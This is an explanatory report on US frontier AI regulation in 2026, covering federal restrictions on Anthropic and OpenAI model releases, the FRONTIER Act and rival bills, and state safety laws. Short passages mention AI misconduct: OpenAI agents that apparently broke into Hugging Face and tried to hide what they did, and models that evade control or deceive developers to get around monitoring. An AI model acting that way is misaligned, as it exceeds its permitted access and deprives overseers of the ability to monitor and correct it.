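The next leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, arrived two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the science adviser, asked OpenAI to release it at first only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

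OpenAI agreed and began the preview on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to The Information. In practice, OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI's own tests had put the model's cyber ability below the level the company classes as critical. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

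The Commerce Department's testing center examined GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. That day Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

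| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Binding letter from the Commerce Department | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Access during the restriction | None until June 26, then Mythos 5 for listed organizations | Customers the government had cleared |
| If the company refused | Criminal and civil penalties | No stated penalty |
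| Open to the public | July 1 (Fable 5), after 19 days | July 9, after 13 days |

### Licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, an activity is forbidden until the government permits it. The order to Anthropic met that definition for foreign users because it required the company to apply for a license, but the request to OpenAI did not meet it. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official cited Executive Order 14409, the June order that disclaims any licensing requirement.

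The denial is legally correct but less convincing as a description of what happened, partly because OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. Kessler's testimony a week later is stronger evidence against it. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order. A company that hears this from the head of the export control bureau will not treat the path as optional.

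However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. The companies also had their own reasons to want the government's experts to test models that could hack.

Critics with quite different politics agreed that the requirements for approval were unclear. In Fortune, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants would at least know what to submit and how to appeal.

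By October the criticism had shifted to the secret framework that grew out of the June order. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the law website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Conner made the same charge in an August article for the Center for American Progress, so the two pieces represent one critic's view, though it is widely shared.

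The phrase "licensing in practice" fits the most capable models in the summer of 2026. It fits the whole industry less well, because officials are known to have restricted releases by only two companies that summer, and both made their models publicly available within three weeks.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

When a licensing system has no published rules, people can suspect officials of using it against companies they dislike, and the administration was in a public dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026, after the dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk," a form of blacklisting for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court when Lutnick's letter arrived.

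Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that on June 22, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivaled Mythos, and that this model met far less political resistance. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the withdrawn model had not seriously frightened officials and that they wanted to hurt a company they were feuding with.

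The comparison with OpenAI's cyber model is imperfect, because OpenAI offered that model through its work with cybersecurity companies and researchers, while Fable 5 was open to the public. When OpenAI prepared a comparable model for general release, the administration restricted it too. Lutnick also lifted the controls after 18 days, which makes a vendetta seem less likely. Even the Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration's motives, acknowledges that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another president might have imposed them.

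The lack of an interagency review is harder to interpret. More reviewers might have noticed if the case was weak, but they would have included the Pentagon.

Anthropic received a binding order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request, and Commerce published no standard to explain the difference. The evidence does not show that Commerce acted out of spite. The House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models in the same way. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules, which Congress has yet to create. Commerce could take a more modest step under its existing regulations. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control that applies to every developer whose model has them.

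## Federal bills on audits, incident reports and emergency orders

Less than six weeks after the letter to Anthropic, six members of the U.S. House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced a bill that would create a statutory process. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. Rival bills would give these powers to other officials or require different proof. None of these bills had passed by early December 2026.

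The bill grew out of a wider draft from early June called the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the July bill as the core of that draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties depend on revenue and spending on AI development. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

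| Developer | Duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time of deployment; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | The above, and publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual outside audit; register; report about every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | All of the above, and hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

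The June draft had used a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that basing coverage on AI spending would spare startups and reach only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

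But a company must meet both conditions, so a laboratory with rich investors and no product would avoid most of the duties. It could spend $12 billion on a model more capable than any on sale and stay in the lowest tier if it earned almost nothing. Until it deployed the model, its only duty would be to report serious incidents to the government.

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a smaller model became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

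Large developers would also have to register to develop or operate a frontier model, by filing an annual statement of who owns the company and whom to contact, and paying a fee. Registration would not be a form of licensing, since the bill gives officials no power to reject a company because they dislike its model.

### Safety frameworks and incident reports

Under the bill, a safety framework would have to explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests its models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the weights. Many developers already publish something similar because of the Seoul commitments or California's law. The bill would add fines for companies that break their own rules, and minimum requirements that the under secretary would have to issue within 180 days.

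A company could still change those rules, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any major change. If the bill had been law in February 2026, Anthropic could probably have dropped its promise to pause, as long as it published its reasons and its new framework met the federal minimum.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

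- given help with a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get from public sources
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Most of the harms that officials talk about, including job loss, discrimination and everyday fraud, are outside this definition.

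Critical safety incidents, a separate category, include theft of model weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that most of these count even if there are no victims, so the government could learn of a near miss. A developer must report an incident to the under secretary within 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

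OpenAI would probably have had to report its July accident under the bill, because the break-in at Hugging Face looks like a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term. But the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company with poor monitoring would have more time to report. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the breach.

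Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the same accident when she and the other sponsors announced the bill, and said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The bill would still keep such incidents largely hidden from the public. The reports would be confidential, although state attorneys general could ask to receive them, and the under secretary's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymous, combined information. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to describe their mistakes, but it also means that a customer could not find out which developer had lost control of a model.

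Employees are another possible source of information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident in confidence. But the under secretary is required to review only the developers' reports and may ignore the rest, and the bill does not protect an employee whose boss finds out. This gap is serious because the company usually knows about a problem long before anyone else.

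### Whether audits only certify paperwork

An audit may confirm only that a developer followed its own procedures, as it could under the September accord. For example, a developer's framework might require an internal panel to check every model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. If the panel asked a model five questions and approved it, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied.

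This criticism applies to the annual audit the bill would require of every large developer. The auditor would report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework and describe any major departures. The audit would still have some value. The auditor could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine internal controls, so a developer would have trouble hiding that its panel never met. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The federal minimum requirements might also rule out a test with five questions. But the bill lets officials decide what those requirements contain, and if they are vague, the audits would be too.

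Very large developers would face a stricter examination from an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the under secretary. The verifier would have to judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. In the example above, it would have to ask whether five questions could reveal the danger at all. It would also examine models the company uses only internally. The criticism about paperwork therefore applies to the annual audit but mostly not to the licensed verifiers, at least as the bill is written.

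The standard that verifiers would apply is weaker than it first appears. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will probably bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

expected damage = 0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion

The model passes easily. Suppose another $1 billion of safety work would halve the chance of disaster, preventing $10 billion in expected damage. That work is well worth doing, but the standard does not require it because the model has already passed. A verifier would also have to estimate both sides of the comparison, and nobody has reliable odds for disasters that have never happened.

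The company doesn't have to accept the verifier's advice either. After each assessment, it has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations. The verifier then has a week to give the under secretary an opinion on whether that response is enough. The public gets a redacted copy of the assessment. A company that refused to fix a problem would face embarrassment and official attention, but the bill has no fine for rejecting the advice itself. The next stronger measure is an emergency order, which requires an imminent danger that many serious weaknesses would not pose.

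### Who would do the verifying

Few organizations could audit AI developers today. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that an independent private market for these audits does not yet exist, so the government should do them first and hand the job over gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a different proposed framework, similarly suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than an industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

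Government testers may not be independent, however. In June, officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its reviews, and the administration was in a public fight with one of the companies under review. A government tester may go easy or hard on a developer to please the president. Private verifiers also have a conflict of interest, since they may go easy on a developer to keep its business. Licensing them is a reasonable compromise, because a verifier that approved a dangerous model could lose its license and therefore all its customers.

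The bill weakens another reason for verifiers to be careful. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. This would protect careless verifiers almost as much as careful ones, though few organizations would take the job without some protection, because one lawsuit over a disaster could ruin them.

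In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but asked for further improvements. Purser is the US policy director of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, and her praise covers the rules for auditors. The bill provides much less legal basis for the government office that would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the under secretary's position is based on a single line in the definitions. This official would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, license the verifiers and review every incident report. The only fees in the bill would fund the register.

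The first assessments would also be slow to arrive. If the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the licensing rules would have been due in January 2027. Very large developers would then have had a year from the first license to hire a verifier, so even with no delays they could have waited until January 2028. The emergency powers do not depend on those rules and could apply at once.

### An emergency order, day by day

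Suppose a licensed verifier finds that a new trick lets ordinary users get a popular model to plan and carry out attacks on city water systems, and that the developer has no quick fix. The verifier concludes that the danger is imminent. It has no power to stop the model, but it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who decides what to do. The table shows what happens if the secretary acts two days after the referral and everyone else uses all the time allowed.

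| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The verifier refers the matter to the secretary, at the end of its 72 hours |
| 5 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 8 | The secretary sends Congress a copy |
| 15 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day it can |
| 45 | The secretary holds the hearing and rules by this date |
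| 50 | The provisional order expires, unless a final order has already replaced it |
| 140 | A final order issued on day 50 expires, unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could waive this step in writing if the danger left no time. The order could be narrow, blocking certain users or requiring a particular safeguard while leaving the model otherwise available, whereas the June letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. However, the secretary could pick the official who runs the hearing, so the developer might not get an independent judge until the case reached a court.

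Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose a model for 45 days before a judge heard any other challenge. Once the developer sued over the final order, the federal district court in Washington would have ten days to set a schedule. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The judge would decide whether the secretary had a reasonable basis for the order, not whether the judge would have made the same choice. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

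The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. A provisional order of the same length would also have ended before any ordinary court review. But Anthropic would have received written reasons for the order and written conditions for lifting it, and could have demanded the government's evidence at a hearing. In June it got a verbal account of the problem and a letter with no supporting facts.

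The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than its ordinary meaning. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster is years away. The secretary might therefore be able to stop a model with some ability to help weapon makers without showing that anyone was about to use it. Courts may read the phrase more strictly, but Congress could settle the question by requiring evidence that the harm itself is likely to happen soon.

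Another clause makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is meant to end improvised measures like the June letter, but it may be easy to get around. Lutnick justified that letter by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and deny acting on a risk of imminent catastrophe. A developer could sue, but would have to convince a court that the stated reason was not the real one.

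An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not distill the model and release the copy.

### How much a violation would cost

A developer that broke the rules on frameworks, audits or incident reports could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day. The maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November:

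$17 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $185 million a day

The smaller fine is about 0.5% of the company's daily revenue, or eight minutes' worth, and the larger is about 5.4%, or 78 minutes' worth. If a suspended model earned more than $10 million a day after running costs, the company could pay the fine for a single violation and still make a profit.

Anthropic would find it harder to pay than its revenue suggests, because it had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. A fine of $1 million a day for the whole quarter would have increased that loss by $92 million, or 16%. Investors would notice, especially if the fine came with a public finding that the company had hidden an incident.

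Fines matter least for emergency orders, which carry stronger penalties. A court must order a violator to comply, and anyone who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years. Few executives would accept that risk to keep a product on sale. A court can also order compliance with the ordinary duties, but violating them carries no such criminal penalty, so enforcement depends more on the fine, which is lower. That fine also burdens small developers more than large ones. A developer with $50 million in revenue over three years takes in about $46,000 a day, so a single day's maximum fine would cost it three weeks of revenue. A penalty set as a share of revenue would treat large and small developers more alike.

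### Rival answers on testing and blocking

The Senate's main effort in September was a draft by John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report based on accounts from aides and others close to the talks. The draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

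This might go further than the FRONTIER Act, since officials could stop a model before anyone had used it and perhaps without showing that disaster was imminent. Much depends on the final wording, but by mid-September the negotiators had not published any text or agreed on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts.

Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. That is shorter than the 30 days in Trump's June order, but companies could not refuse. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the NSA could then only share voluntary guidance. A developer could still release a model on the twenty-first day even if NSA testers had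 found the day before that it could shut down a power grid. Another Warner bill would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release, which would at least leave more time to find problems.

The fine for withholding a model under S. 5061 is at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available. The actual fine might be much larger, but the daily minimum is less than Anthropic's revenue in one minute.

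The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off a model. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," while Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes it as applying when a deployed model causes such harm. Under the second reading, officials would have to wait for a disaster before acting. The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue. Senator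 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a kill switch bill in the Senate.

A working off switch is useful under any law, since an emergency order has little effect if the developer can't carry it out. But people still need a way to decide when to use the switch, so this bill would work better alongside a system of tests than as a replacement for one.

The older U.S. Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets the strictest condition on release. The Energy Department would have to start a testing program within 90 days, and no one could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even as open source, without taking part. The penalty is at least $1 million a day. The rule is easy to apply because officials need to prove only that a developer did not take part. However, it does not by itself keep a dangerous model off the market if its developer does take part.

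Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The company had lost two models to an unexplained order four months earlier, so it had an obvious reason to want a judge involved from the start, and it would also benefit if the government found it harder to act.

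| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a model | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal license | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgment is enough for the first 45 days |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Undecided in September | The government | That the model is unsafe, by a standard still under negotiation |
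| Warner's Secure AI Act | NSA | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly concerns shutdown controls | Homeland security secretary | Catastrophic harm, or the ability to cause it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department | The law bars release by developers that do not take part | That the developer did not take part |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators without a license | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

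The largest practical difference between the bills is who has to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act the government acts first and the developer sues later, while under Anthropic's bill the government must persuade a judge before it acts. Acting first is better when a model is helping attackers today and hours matter, but going to a judge first is better when officials are mistaken or have a grudge. Forty-five days is a long time to leave the decision with one official, so the secretary could instead act alone for a few days and then need a judge's approval. This combination seems possible because federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases.

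### Why no bill has passed

The sponsors had some early momentum. Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass the kill switch bill within the year because AI models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). On September 16, a bipartisan group led by Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, pressed House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)).

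*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

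The Republican leadership was also unconvinced that a law was necessary. Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could police themselves, and from September 29 he could point to an accord in which they had promised to do so. By then the midterm campaign was taking up most members' time.

Supporters of regulation were divided as well, mainly over how far a federal law should override state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state law would do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Some advocacy groups opposed the draft outright (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The FRONTIER Act has a narrower override, which won over some critics.

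All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and choose the committee chairs, so they, rather than Johnson, Thune and Cruz, will decide which bills reach the floor. This will strengthen the negotiating position of Democrats who want government experts to test models and of those who want to leave more power to the states.

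The new majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. This favors a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which already has Republican sponsors, over one that only Democrats support. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, backed the act in July as "not perfect" but able to pass.

Trump might object to the clause that makes emergency orders the only legal way to stop a model for imminent catastrophic risk. His administration has shown it can get models withdrawn or delayed without such a law, and this one would require deadlines, written reasons and court review in cases where it now has few limits. Developers have the opposite interest, and after June they may lobby for a law that many of them would once have resisted.

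## State laws and the attempt to override them

While Congress debated these bills, three states passed laws on frontier models. California's has been in force since January 1, 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois enacted its law in 2026. These are the only American statutes written mainly for frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would override much of them.

### Why states moved first

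*Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) describes American states as "regulators of first resort" for new technologies on which Congress has been slow to legislate. Congress has been slow partly because most bills in the U.S. Senate need support from both parties. In California, New York and Illinois, Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers, and a simple majority is usually enough to pass a bill.

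A state can regulate the business a company does with its residents, even if the company is based elsewhere. A developer could refuse to serve California, but it would lose a market of about 39 million people. It could also build a separate model for Californians, but that makes little sense when training a frontier model costs so much. In practice, a developer has one leading model and one set of safety procedures for the whole country. If Californian law holds it to a promise to test that model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the test also covers the model Texans use.

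Courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states that no state may burden that trade excessively, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that AI proposals in California and New York would impose costs on the rest of the country that outweigh their local benefits. The firm invests in AI companies and would gain if courts agreed. Such arguments have been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states.

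### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went much further than anything now in force. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough hardware to train such a model.

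The most serious violations, such as those that caused injury, carried a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have been:

0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He considered it too stringent and one-size-fits-all, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, and asked a group of researchers for an alternative. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency and more independent scrutiny.

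Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly adopted the first recommendation, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It dropped SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, shutdown requirement, yearly audits and checks on cloud customers. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a hundredth of what the earlier bill would have allowed in the example above. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

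Newsom had also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same problem because it uses the same 10^26 threshold. But a badly chosen threshold does less harm under SB 53, which requires developers who cross it to publish documents, than under SB 1047, which could have kept their products off the market.

### New York and Illinois

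The New York legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In both California and New York, the governor stopped an attempt to give the state a say over model releases.

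The table compares the vetoed bill with the laws that California and New York ended up with.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
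| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Bar on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | No | No |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Safety staff protected; large developers need an anonymous channel | No new protection |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
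| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Bullock considers the transparency rules in Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, substantially identical to California's. SB 315 is also the only one of the three state laws to require an outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill Newsom vetoed would also have required one.

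The audits may be weak. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but few such standards exist yet for auditing frontier models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as under the September accord, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Bullock blames the state's limited capacity rather than the drafting, since few state governments could run a technical program for companies based on the other side of the country.

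Other states have taken up the same idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The Michigan bill came from a Republican, so the idea isn't confined to Democrats. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

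### The first year of SB 53

The most visible result of California's law is the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. Bullock calls xAI's framework "barebones" and says it covers the company's practices only in cursory and general terms, although Elon Musk has often warned that superintelligence could end humanity. Bullock still thinks the framework complies with the law. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but it has few grounds to do so if the company promised little.

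Outsiders can learn much less about incidents. A developer must send its incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymous, combined information. Until then, a developer could report a serious incident without the public knowing.

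The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 physically hurt nobody, but OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in because the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. That part applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior, so a company's lawyers could argue either way. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both theft and loss of control.

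### The moratorium and the executive order

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them all at once in 2025, when Republicans in Congress added a clause to a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." Hung (2026) stresses that the clause would have blocked state laws even where there was no federal rule for them to conflict with, and there was no federal rule for frontier models.

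Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the clause, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In November, House Republicans considered attaching a new version to the annual defense bill, and Trump endorsed the idea, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. They dropped that version too. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* explains that some Republicans wanted to protect the states' right to pass laws against fraud and harm to children.

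Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered most onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

The order could not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, but not to a president's instructions to federal officials. An agency rule can override state law only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models that could support such a rule. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court applied the limit on presidential power to an instruction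 from President George W. Bush. He had told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because Congress had not turned the international ruling into domestic law.

The task force therefore has to persuade a judge, like any other party. It can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with an existing federal statute, or violates free speech by forcing companies to publish statements. The free speech argument might work best against SB 53, which consists largely of duties to publish. But courts let governments require businesses to disclose facts, and a safety framework is at least partly a factual account of what a company does.

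The administration uses political pressure as well as lawsuits. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. Such pressure can work without any legal authority, but it has much less effect on Democratic officials in California or New York.

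The campaign did not stop frontier AI laws from spreading. Six months after the order, states were "increasingly" doing what Trump had warned them not to do, according to the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026). California's law remained in effect that summer, and Illinois enacted its own. Levy adds that legislators had retreated from broader bills, including some that would have held developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them. Governors worried about hurting the industry may have done more to limit state regulation than the White House.

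### Three ways to write an override

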